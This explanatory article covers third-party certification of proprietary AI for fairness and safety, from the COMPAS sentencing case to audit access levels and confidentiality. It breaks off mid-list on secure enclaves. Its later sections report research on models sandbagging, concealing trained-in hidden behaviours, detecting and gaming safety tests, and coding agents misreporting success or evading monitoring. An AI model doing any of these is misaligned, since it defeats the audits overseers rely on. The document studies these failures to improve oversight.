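# Third-Party Certification of Proprietary AI Systems for Fairness and Safety

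## What is a third-party AI certifier, and why use one?

A third-party AI certifier is an organisation that examines an AI system and attests whether it meets a stated standard. It is independent of both the system's developer and the customer who uses it. Certifiers are useful because companies sell software that ranks job applicants, sets insurance premiums and estimates whether a convicted person will reoffend, and they often treat its workings as a trade secret. The people it assesses then cannot check whether it is accurate or fair. Much the same is true of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, though the worry there is more often about safety.

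### The Loomis case

The usual example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis with five counts over a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's risk-assessment program. COMPAS rates defendants from one to ten on their risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge cited the scores among the reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

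Loomis could see the scores but not how COMPAS arrived at them, because Northpointe would not disclose how it weighed the factors. He argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. The court disagreed, reasoning that COMPAS drew largely on criminal history and that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as how many times police had arrested him. The trial judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

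This is a rather weak answer to the secrecy complaint, because checking the inputs does not show whether the formula turns them into a good prediction, and Loomis wanted to challenge the formula. A defence expert had testified that the trial court did not know which population COMPAS compared him with. New York had tested the program on its own offenders and found it satisfactory, but Wisconsin had not finished such a study. In California, a 2007 report found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 report called it reliable, though its violence scale fell short of the conventional standard. Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at nearly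 twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

The court required any report with COMPAS scores to warn the judge, among other things, that the method is secret, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and that some studies raise questions about its treatment of minority offenders. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, doubted that the warning would help much, since a judge who learns that a score may be biased still doesn't know how far to discount it. The court had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief, and Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote separately that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem".

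Certification offers a compromise in this kind of impasse. The company shows the system to one trusted examiner instead of to everyone, and the public gets a verdict it has reason to believe. A certifier under a duty of secrecy could have run COMPAS on Wisconsin records and reported how often it was wrong, and about whom, without publishing any of its weights. But the certifier would not have told Loomis why his own score was high, because a certificate covers a system, not an individual decision. A person who wants to contest a particular result needs more than a certificate. It is harder to give the public reason to believe the verdict than to keep the system secret, because the company under examination often chooses and pays the examiner.

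### Who reviews, and what the review is

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe three conventional types of audit. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone the customer hires checks the product, usually to see whether it meets the contract. A public agency conducts a second-party audit when it tests a facial-recognition system for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an "ostensibly independent" body does the checking, typically against standards fixed in advance. Their examples of third-party auditors include a non-profit that Facebook engaged to study its effect on human rights in Myanmar and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff who review a medical AI tool before sale.

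The term "third-party" has no settled meaning. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, reserve it for researchers who test a system without the company's approval, and call hired ones "external". In current policy debate, the term has a wider sense. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) applies it to any assessor outside the companies that develop or deploy the system. Several US laws and bills call such a body an "independent verification organization".

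An audit is a systematic check of a system or a company against stated claims, rules or standards. An evaluation is a narrower test of what a model does or can do, such as feeding a hiring program a thousand CVs and recording which ones it shortlists. One audit may contain many evaluations, along with interviews and a review of the company's records. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) also treats independence as part of the difference, suggesting that a product team's check of its own work might better be called an evaluation, however thorough it is.

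Certification is an examiner's formal statement of whether a system meets a particular standard. Many audits end without one. A confidential reviewer is an outsider who sees secret material under a duty of confidence and reports conclusions, with or without a certificate. In accreditation, a higher body vouches that the certifier is competent and impartial. Raji and colleagues compared thirteen audit schemes, from organic food to nursing homes, and found accreditation in every case where the company chose and paid its own third-party auditor.

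A certificate means only as much as the standard behind it, and safety and fairness need different standards. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) sketches one of each. For safety, a self-driving car would have to show, with 95% statistical confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a benchmark taken from American roads in 2012. Even a car with no fatal accidents would need to drive roughly 265 million miles to pass. For fairness, a program that screens job applicants must not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%. This limit comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, which divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a program shortlists 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the result (the impact ratio) is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7, and the program fails because the ratio is below 0.8.

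Safety is about how much harm a system does to anyone, and fairness is about how it treats one group compared with another. A system can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a self-driving car might be safer than the average human driver overall but still hit dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones. The two tests also need different evidence. Serious accidents are rare, so a safety examiner has to draw conclusions from a lot of testing in which none occurred. A fairness examiner may need only last year's hiring records, if they show which group each applicant belonged to.

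### Where the idea came from

Proposals for confidential review of proprietary systems predate the current wave of AI. *Beyond Innovation and Competition* (Pasquale, 2010) dealt with search engines and internet providers, which could demote a website or slow its traffic without users noticing. Pasquale accepted that Google had a case for secrecy, since spammers would exploit a published ranking formula, and proposed "qualified transparency", in which the company would disclose its methods only to a dedicated monitoring body. The model was the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges see national-security secrets in a controlled setting. Pasquale imagined a council of lawyers, engineers and programmers who would study the secret material together in "reading rooms", issue reports on suspect practices, and refer unresolved complaints to a federal regulator. Pasquale left open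 whether the council should be public or private.

A footnote in the same article quotes an early objection from the legal scholar David Levine. After looking at disputes over secret voting-machine software, he thought it "dubious" that a body run or chosen by the government could adequately protect the public, because that protection would depend entirely on trust in the body. People proposing later versions of the idea have not solved this problem, but have mostly tried to explain what would make the trust reasonable.

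*Privacy and Accountability in Black-Box Medicine* (Ford and Price, 2016) argues that verifying medical software can put patients' privacy at risk, as well as a company's secrets. Software that predicts which drug will suit which patient learns from medical records, and outsiders who want to verify its predictions may need those same records, so more accountability means less privacy for patients. Ford and Price proposed legal limits on how anyone may collect, use and disclose the data, independent gatekeepers to control what passes between developers and verifiers, and security rules against leaks. The gatekeepers would protect patients' privacy from the verifiers as well as protecting the public from the software. In a published reply, *A Comment on Privacy and Accountability in Black Box Medicine*, Schneider praised them for weighing the costs of regulation against its benefits and warned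 that anxious governments often skip that step.

Tutt mainly proposed a federal agency that would keep certain dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective. The article presents certification as a much lighter option, a way to have outsiders vouch for code or training data while "helping to preserve the trade secrecy". Tutt also reprinted a scale of Pasquale's on which disclosure varies by depth, audience and timing. It ranges from a cursory look by a few outside experts, perhaps years late, to immediate and thorough disclosure to the whole public. Depth and audience can vary separately, so a certifier could examine a system deeply while the audience stays small. If the certifier gets only a cursory look, the more valuable part of this arrangement is lost.

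Companies were already buying AI audits by 2022, when Raji and colleagues asked what made an audit worth having. They looked at how other industries choose auditors, pay them, give them access and act on their findings. They concluded that a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" when the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards. From then on, the discussion was at least as much about how to design the auditing institution as about secrecy.

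### What else could be done about a secret system

The simplest alternative to certification is to publish the system's method. If Northpointe had released its formula, any statistician could have tested it, and nobody would have needed to take an examiner's word. But publication permanently ends the company's secret, and it can also expose personal data or, for a frontier model, give its capabilities to people who would misuse them. The strength of these objections depends on the system. The risk that people will game a published method is serious for a search engine, but it is a weak excuse for keeping COMPAS secret, since a defendant cannot change an arrest record. The *Harvard Law Review* comment suggested that courts might exclude tools whose makers keep the method secret. A government can always insist on disclosure when it is the customer, and for sentencing that seems better than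 relying on a certificate.

A government agency can do the same confidential examination as a private certifier, with more power. It can demand documents, it need not depend on the company for its next contract, and it can block a sale. AI Now's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) emphasizes the power to block sales most. Citing the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, it argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency made companies produce evidence before they could sell them. Fines after the fact are weaker because large technology firms budget for them.

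The Federal Trade Commission lacked the staff to oversee AI systems, so a 2022 bill in Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, called for 75 new posts there. Government oversight also faces political resistance. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* counts licensing and mandatory audits as part of an "onslaught" of regulation. A large part of the case for using a private certifier is that it can charge for its work and hire as demand grows, but relying on those fees also gives it a conflict of interest.

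Courts can also order a company to disclose its secrets to the other side under a protective order, which forbids the recipients to pass them on. Judges do this regularly with source code in patent suits. Wexler (2018), in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, argued that criminal defendants should have at least as much access, and that courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases at all. In Wexler's account, the privilege has no real historical basis, harms defendants and is not needed to protect the secret's owner. Samuelson (2017), in *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases*, agreed, and pointed out that judges created the privilege in most states, so judges can correct it.

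For someone in Loomis's position, review by a defence expert is better than certification. Unlike a certifier, the expert works for the defendant. The expert has every reason to look for faults and can examine the specific score that harmed the defendant.

Litigation is a poor way to inform everyone else. It starts only after someone has suffered harm and found a lawyer, and an expert who discovers a flaw may have to keep it confidential, so the next defendant has to start over. Pasquale thought very restrictive protective orders were themselves a barrier. Protective orders are also routine. Stanford Law School's *New Data on an Old Problem* (2024) found that, over a ten-year span, most federal judges never refused one that both parties had agreed on. A certifier at least publishes a verdict, and can reach it before the system goes into use.

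Outsiders can also test an AI system without the company's permission. Journalists and academics have made many of the best-known discoveries of algorithmic bias this way, including ProPublica's, and they have no client to favor. But they lack access to the company's internal systems. In a hypothetical example from Farley and Lansang, an auditor sends an insurer a batch of test applications and finds that customers in certain parts of town get higher quotes. An uninvited tester could find this too, but the auditor can also examine the insurer's systems, trace the cause to old data from a time when those areas had unusually many young drivers, and get it fixed.

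Companies can also block uninvited testers. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying how its advertising system might spread political misinformation, saying that their data collection broke its terms of service. Raji and colleagues list similar cases, in which Instagram made legal threats against the German group AlgorithmWatch and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society critics.

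Official examiners still need these outsiders, because an examiner with excellent access can fail to ask the right question. The US government's standards institute, NIST, tested commercial facial-recognition software for years without measuring whether errors differed by race. Gender Shades, an outside study, led NIST to measure this, and NIST found that some of the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

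## How much access does a certifier need?

The access a certifier needs depends on what it certifies. It can calculate a hiring program's impact ratio from a good set of inputs and outputs. It needs much more access to support a claim that a frontier model won't help anyone build a weapon, and even complete access may not be enough.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for deeper access and describes four types. Black-box access lets an examiner send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access gives a full view. Outside-the-box access covers material beyond the system itself, such as training data, documents and the company's own test results. It can accompany any of the others, but an examiner could in principle have all of a company's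 paperwork and no way to try the product. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) still uses these categories to describe what evidence an auditor can get.

### Black-box access

With black-box access, the examiner chooses the inputs and records the outputs. For a frontier model, the company may also supply versions from several points in training, a version without safety training, or the reasoning the model writes before it answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies all of these as black-box access because the examiner still sees only outputs.

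Black-box access is enough to prove that a problem exists. If a model writes a working cyberattack once, a certifier knows it can without seeing its weights. Black-box access is also enough to measure how often a system errs on a given set of cases, and for which groups, which is most of what a fairness audit needs to establish. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields evidence about the actual system. It also works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. Some practitioners think it is usually sufficient. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by someone who does such audits commercially, dismisses the case made by Casper and colleagues as the product of academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia.

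For a fairness audit, the examiner also needs realistic records of people to run through the system. The records must show which group each person belongs to and, for many fairness measures, what happened to them later. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits with poor data. They trained one model to predict which of about 26,000 people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and another to predict which low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They then gave a simulated auditor smaller and less complete sets of records.

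In one parole simulation, the model's true rate of labelling people as future reoffenders was seven percentage points higher for black people than for white people. Over 10% of audits that sampled 1,000 people found that the model disadvantaged white people instead, as did 25% of audits that sampled 500. Leaving out a single important input when querying the model could also mislead the auditor. Audits based on totals of right and wrong predictions for each group were much more reliable, even after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy. A certifier may therefore be able to measure a gap without individual records, but it would have to trust whoever calculated the totals.

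Other limits are harder to fix with better data. A company that knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. An examiner who sees only outputs can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't help much either. Casper and colleagues point out that its stated reasons often differ from the process that produced the answer. More fundamentally, they object that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave without further assumptions.

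### What a clean test run proves

Suppose an examiner runs 3,000 independent tests and the system passes every one. If the system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. At any higher rate, the examiner would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

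If people use the system a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 failures a day. The real number might be zero, but the examiner can't tell from these tests. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the examiner would need about three million tests without a failure. By the same formula, a self-driving car would have to drive 265 million miles without a fatal accident to meet Tutt's standard.

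Whether 1,000 possible failures a day are acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does. They hardly matter for a program that recommends films, but 3,000 tests without a failure are far too few for one that recommends drug doses.

This calculation assumes that the tests resemble random draws from real use. That assumption is weak because examiners usually write or choose the tests themselves, often before the public has used the product. Suppose 1% of real requests are in a language the examiner didn't test, and the system fails on all of them. That makes 10,000 failures a day, ten times the supposed upper bound, and more tests in the other languages would never reveal them.

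Independence can fail too. If the 3,000 tests are rewordings of 30 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, for which the bound is about 10%. Malicious users break the assumptions altogether because they search for inputs that make the system fail. A fault that random requests would trigger once in ten billion can occur daily after someone finds the right prompt and posts it online.

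### Grey-box access

Grey-box access helps with part of this problem. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and a grey-box examiner may be able to read those probabilities directly. If a model gives a particular bad reply to a question once in 10,000 tries, an examiner who asks 100 times will almost certainly miss it. With the probabilities, the examiner can calculate the chance of that reply without having to see it. Grey-box access can also include the responses of safety filters, which show whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

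An examiner with a partial view of the internals still has to think of the right questions, and that view rarely explains why a system behaves as it does. This access also exposes more of the company's secrets, since someone who collects enough of a model's output probabilities can work out details of its size and design.

"Grey-box" has no fixed meaning. For Charnock and colleagues, grey-box access includes the right to train a model further on the examiner's own data, which Casper and colleagues reserve for white-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to usage logs, the instructions given to the model and records of the tools it used, but not to the model's internals. Readers therefore learn very little from a certificate that mentions only "grey-box access", so the certifier should list what it received.

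### White-box access

White-box access covers everything inside the system. For a neural network, this means its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the values it computes while handling an input) and its gradients (how a small change to the input or weights would change the output). If the system is a simple scoring formula, the examiner can read off how much each answer counts, which is what Loomis wanted to know. A frontier model has too many weights to read this way, so examiners mostly use white-box access to run better tests.

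Gradients let an examiner search for failures systematically, because they indicate which changes to an input would push the model closer to a bad output. Further training, called fine-tuning, can uncover abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. This matters if customers can modify the model or a thief might steal it. White-box access also lets an examiner study what the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of an examiner who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. From outputs alone, the examiner can only collect conversations in which the chatbot didn't pander. Showing that the model's internal activity contains no trace of whether the user is liberal or conservative would be stronger evidence. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly in this way.

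Two later experiments tested auditing methods on models with planted faults, and they only partly support the argument for white-box access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. When the agent used ordinary conversation, its guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time. The best black-box tool, which used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but helped little or not at all on harder ones.

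The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it sometimes failed to use good evidence its tools had produced. The black-box tools also included ways of prompting that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. An examiner with white-box access can also use all the black-box tools. The result is more useful for deciding how an examiner should spend its time than for deciding how much access to request.

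*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human auditors could detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partner organisations prepared five models, two of which they had trained to underperform on certain tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to find out which models were sandbagging. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three of the others. Studying outputs mostly misled the auditors. Measurements of the models' internals showed more promise but also raised false alarms. In a second round, the auditors had 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training brought back the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved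 the others too, which made them look as if they had been sandbagging.

Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the other team was deliberately trying to fool the auditors, as a dishonest developer might. Still, a certifier can't currently tell whether a model is safe by inspecting its weights, though being allowed to train the model did help the auditors.

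### Outside-the-box access

An examiner with outside-the-box access might receive training data, design documents, incident records and the results of the company's own tests, and might interview staff. Charnock and colleagues show how much this access can vary. For internal testing, a company might offer as little as a yes-or-no statement about its findings, which the examiner would have to take on trust, or as much as complete reports and transcripts.

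Records like these can show whether the company did the tests it says it did, whether it published only the flattering results, and what it did after finding a fault, none of which an examiner can learn from testing the system. They also help the examiner trace a fault to its source. For example, if the people who rated a model's answers during training came from a narrow section of society, that may suggest which biases the model learned. And an examiner who knows what the company has already tested can concentrate on other things.

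But documents can't show how the system behaves, so someone has to test it by asking it questions. A company may have carefully removed dangerous chemistry from the training data and still have a model that can work the chemistry out.

Records of real use are especially valuable because they avoid the need to guess which tests would be representative. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%. The sessions came from one public collection and from the research organisation Transluce's work, so the rates may not hold for all users. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that company staff have the deepest technical access, while outside users often see behaviour that controlled tests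 miss.

### Is the tested system the one in use?

A test result is no use to the public if the company runs a different system from the one tested. A dishonest company could give the examiner a more careful version of its product, but the versions can also differ without any intent to deceive. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a frontier company has many models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, and an examiner may see only the best-behaved. A model's behaviour also depends on its written instructions, its safety filters and the tools it can use. The examiner therefore has to check that the whole set-up matches the one customers get, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the two.

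Even the right system may behave differently when someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such ability to nearly the American level within months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, named Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models in which the lab Neo Research found this ability.

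A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, and the evidence on whether it does is less clear. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company did little to estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment in one test environment, where Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs normally and in 7% when a line in the prompt described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version cheated in 57% of runs without that line and 53% with it.

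Those results suggest that models do better in tests than in real use. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that at OpenAI, six models all did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The line in peralice's experiment also gave the purpose of the benchmark, so the two findings may be compatible.

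This is worse for a certifier than a consistent bias, which it could correct by lowering every score. If the direction of the error depends on what a model takes the test to be about, a correction that suits one test may be wrong for the next. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. That was probably the right decision, and a certifier should be free to make it. A certifier could also compare test results with records of real use, but a black-box examiner doesn't have those records.

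### The four AI Assurance Levels

A certifier can give less assurance after three weeks of queries than after three years inside a company, so Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit of a frontier AI company should state its AI Assurance Level (AAL). The level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not how favorable that conclusion is. An auditor could reach a very high AAL and still conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible.

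| Level | Duration | Scope | Main access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | One system and the decisions about it | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Limited: can find glaring problems, but relies heavily on the company's word |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | One or more systems and wider company practice | Grey-box access, safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Moderate: can find negligence and selective reporting, but probably not fraud |
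| AAL-3 | Several years | All company activities | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | High: can find most concealment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The whole company, including its computing hardware | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Very high: can find deliberate and well-resourced deception |

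AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ most in whose evidence the auditor uses. A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no sign that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, checks that staff followed the release procedure and confirms that the audited model is the one in use. The auditor still assumes that the parts it samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it. At AAL-3, the auditor largely stops assuming honesty, and AAL-4 is meant to satisfy parties who expect cheating, such as two governments with an arms-control treaty.

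Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. These might be companies that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They don't say who should have AAL-3 or AAL-4, because neither is feasible yet. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, given heavy investment.

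They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, a million dollars or more at AAL-2, and several million a year at the two highest levels. That is a small expense for a frontier company. The levels aren't meant for small firms that sell products like CV-screening software, for which the expense would be unreasonable.

The recommendations are modest compared with the concerns behind them. An AAL-2 audit would probably not catch a company that tried to deceive its auditor, so for now even the most advanced companies would get a certificate that partly depends on their honesty. Several of the paper's many contributors also work for organisations that assess AI systems, which would gain business if companies adopted the proposal. The levels are still a clear improvement on certificates that don't disclose how deep the audit went.

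### Why an approval expires

An approval applies to the system that the examiner tested. If the company retrains the model, the new version has passed none of the 3,000 tests that the old one passed. The old results may still be a good guide if the change was small, but somebody has to establish that. Seemingly minor changes, such as connecting a model to a new tool or making a safety filter slightly more permissive, can matter a great deal. A fairness result can go out of date even if nobody touches the software, because a change in the mix of applicants can change the impact ratio.

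A one-off review is cheaper, has a clear end, and gives the public a definite statement about a specific version. For a hiring formula that changes once a year, repeating the review at each change may be enough. But frontier companies change their products so often that Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

One proposal is to review each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors would review slow-changing areas such as management and security once or twice a year, review again after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring to track the product's day-to-day behaviour. Each certificate would specify the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the system. A material change in any of these would suspend or downgrade the certificate until someone had checked the change.

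Continuous review is also harder to game, because a company can't prepare for it as it would for an exam. But it is expensive and requires ongoing access to the company's systems, and years of working together may make an auditor less willing to give bad news. There is also no agreement on what counts as a material change. If every small update suspends the certificate, companies will put off useful repairs or stop reporting changes, but if almost no update does, the certificate is no better than one based on a one-off review.

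### The case for limiting access

Companies' main objection is security. An examiner who can switch off a model's safeguards could misuse the model, and one who learns how the safeguards work could leak information that helps attackers. Examiners who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. White-box access is the most dangerous, because someone who knows enough about the internals might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave testing by inputs and outputs as an example.

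Casper and colleagues call Google's claim unsubstantiated. On security, they argue that an examiner doesn't need a copy of the model. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and let the examiner run analyses there, or have the examiner work on its premises under a secrecy agreement. They add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rivals regularly try to hire them. These arguments answer the worry about trade secrets well, but they are less complete for dangerous capabilities, where a single leak could do a great deal of harm. Casper and colleagues also concede that designing remote access that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem.

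Deeper access also takes up company staff's time, because they have to set up the safeguards, supervise visitors and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard procedures, so that the two sides don't negotiate everything afresh, and having one staff member coordinate each evaluation. These measures would reduce the work, though probably not by much for the first companies to try them.

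Delay is a more awkward problem. They consider one to three weeks usually enough to find only the obvious faults, because the examiner has no time to design new tests or repeat tests that went wrong. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. But a longer review can delay a release, and if the company keeps working on the model during the review, the report may cover a version that nobody will use.

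They propose matching the access to the stakes. Black-box access and a little information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. A large jump in ability would call for grey-box access and substantial information, and white-box access would be for the biggest advances and for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. But someone has to judge how big the jump is before the examination starts, when only the company has the evidence.

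## How can secret systems be examined without leaks?

A confidential examination involves several kinds of secret, including the company's code and weights and the personal data in the test set. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, which a thief who copies the weights avoids paying. For personal data, *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, gives the example of an examiner who needs loan applicants' records to find out whether a lender's software discriminates.

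Examiners also need to keep their test questions secret. If a company sees the questions, they can end up in the training data, sometimes by accident, and the next test result will be misleadingly high. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence from Xu and colleagues that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 language models. Publishing the findings can also be dangerous. If an examiner discovers a way around a model's safeguards, a full public report would show everyone else how to use it.

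### Confidentiality agreements

Most examinations rely on a non-disclosure agreement, in which the examiner promises to use the secret material only for the examination and not to pass it on. Such agreements are ordinary business practice. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. Lawyers and doctors also have a professional duty of secrecy that applies whatever the contract says, and they can lose their licence for breaching it. AI examiners have no long-established profession with such a duty, so a lot depends on the wording of the contract.

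An agreement can protect the company's secrets and still let the examiner publish a verdict if it sets separate terms for each. For COMPAS, the contract could list the formula, the source code and the defendants' records as confidential. It could let the examiner report which version was tested, the standard used, the number and type of tests, the error rates for each group, and whether the program passed. The company might get ten working days to read the draft, correct factual errors and point out any listed secret, but it could not change or withhold the verdict. A neutral person would settle disagreements about whether a sentence revealed a secret.

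Small changes to a confidentiality agreement can silence the examiner. If "confidential information" includes the results, the examiner can't report them. If publication requires the company's consent, the company can block a bad result. A non-disparagement clause can make accurate criticism a breach of contract. If the examiner may not reveal that the examination took place, the company can hire another examiner without disclosing the first attempt. A ban on contacting regulators is the most worrying, because it could prevent an examiner who has found something dangerous from reporting it to them.

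Brundage and colleagues note that frontier companies usually negotiate these contracts one by one and that the public rarely sees the terms. Readers of a certificate therefore can't tell which of these clauses the examiner accepted. A certifier could easily fix this by including the contract's publication clauses in the certificate, since they contain no trade secrets.

Examiners should delay publishing dangerous findings and keep some details secret. The contract could give the company, say, 90 days to repair a fault. The examiner would then publish how serious the fault was but not how to exploit it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a summary or redacted report for the public and a full one for the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators.

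The main weakness of a contract is that it punishes leaks only after they happen. If someone copies a frontier model's weights, a lawsuit can't make them secret again, and a small auditing firm couldn't pay for the damage. It may also be impossible to prove who leaked them. The company's promises to the examiner have the same weakness. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and promises not to log test prompts have long kept outsiders' questions confidential at Google. That may well be true, but an outside examiner has no good way to check.

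### Secure rooms and supervised access

A company can also make it physically harder to take information away. In a secure reading room, like the ones Pasquale imagined for search engines, examiners leave their phones outside and work on a computer with no internet connection, and staff check their notes before they leave. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team. They also suggest that an AI system might analyse or summarise material too sensitive even for that, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

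Continuous review might justify keeping reviewers on site permanently. One group that wrote to NTIA recommended copying the New York Federal Reserve, which places a team inside every major bank in the city.

With supervised remote access, the examiner sends commands to the company's servers through a controlled connection. Casper and colleagues suggest this even for white-box tests. The company can limit the commands, record them and block large downloads. NTIA also recommends vetting researchers before they get access to sensitive components.

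These arrangements protect the company well, but they do much less to protect the examiner from it. The company owns the machines and can watch everything that happens on them, so it can read the test questions and see which parts of the system the examiner finds suspicious. A dishonest company could also connect the examiner to a different model.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a sealed area of a computer chip. It runs a program on data that even the computer's owner can't read. An examination in an enclave goes roughly like this:

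1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise signatures made with that key.
2. The chip starts the enclave, encrypts its memory with a fresh key and loads the examination program.
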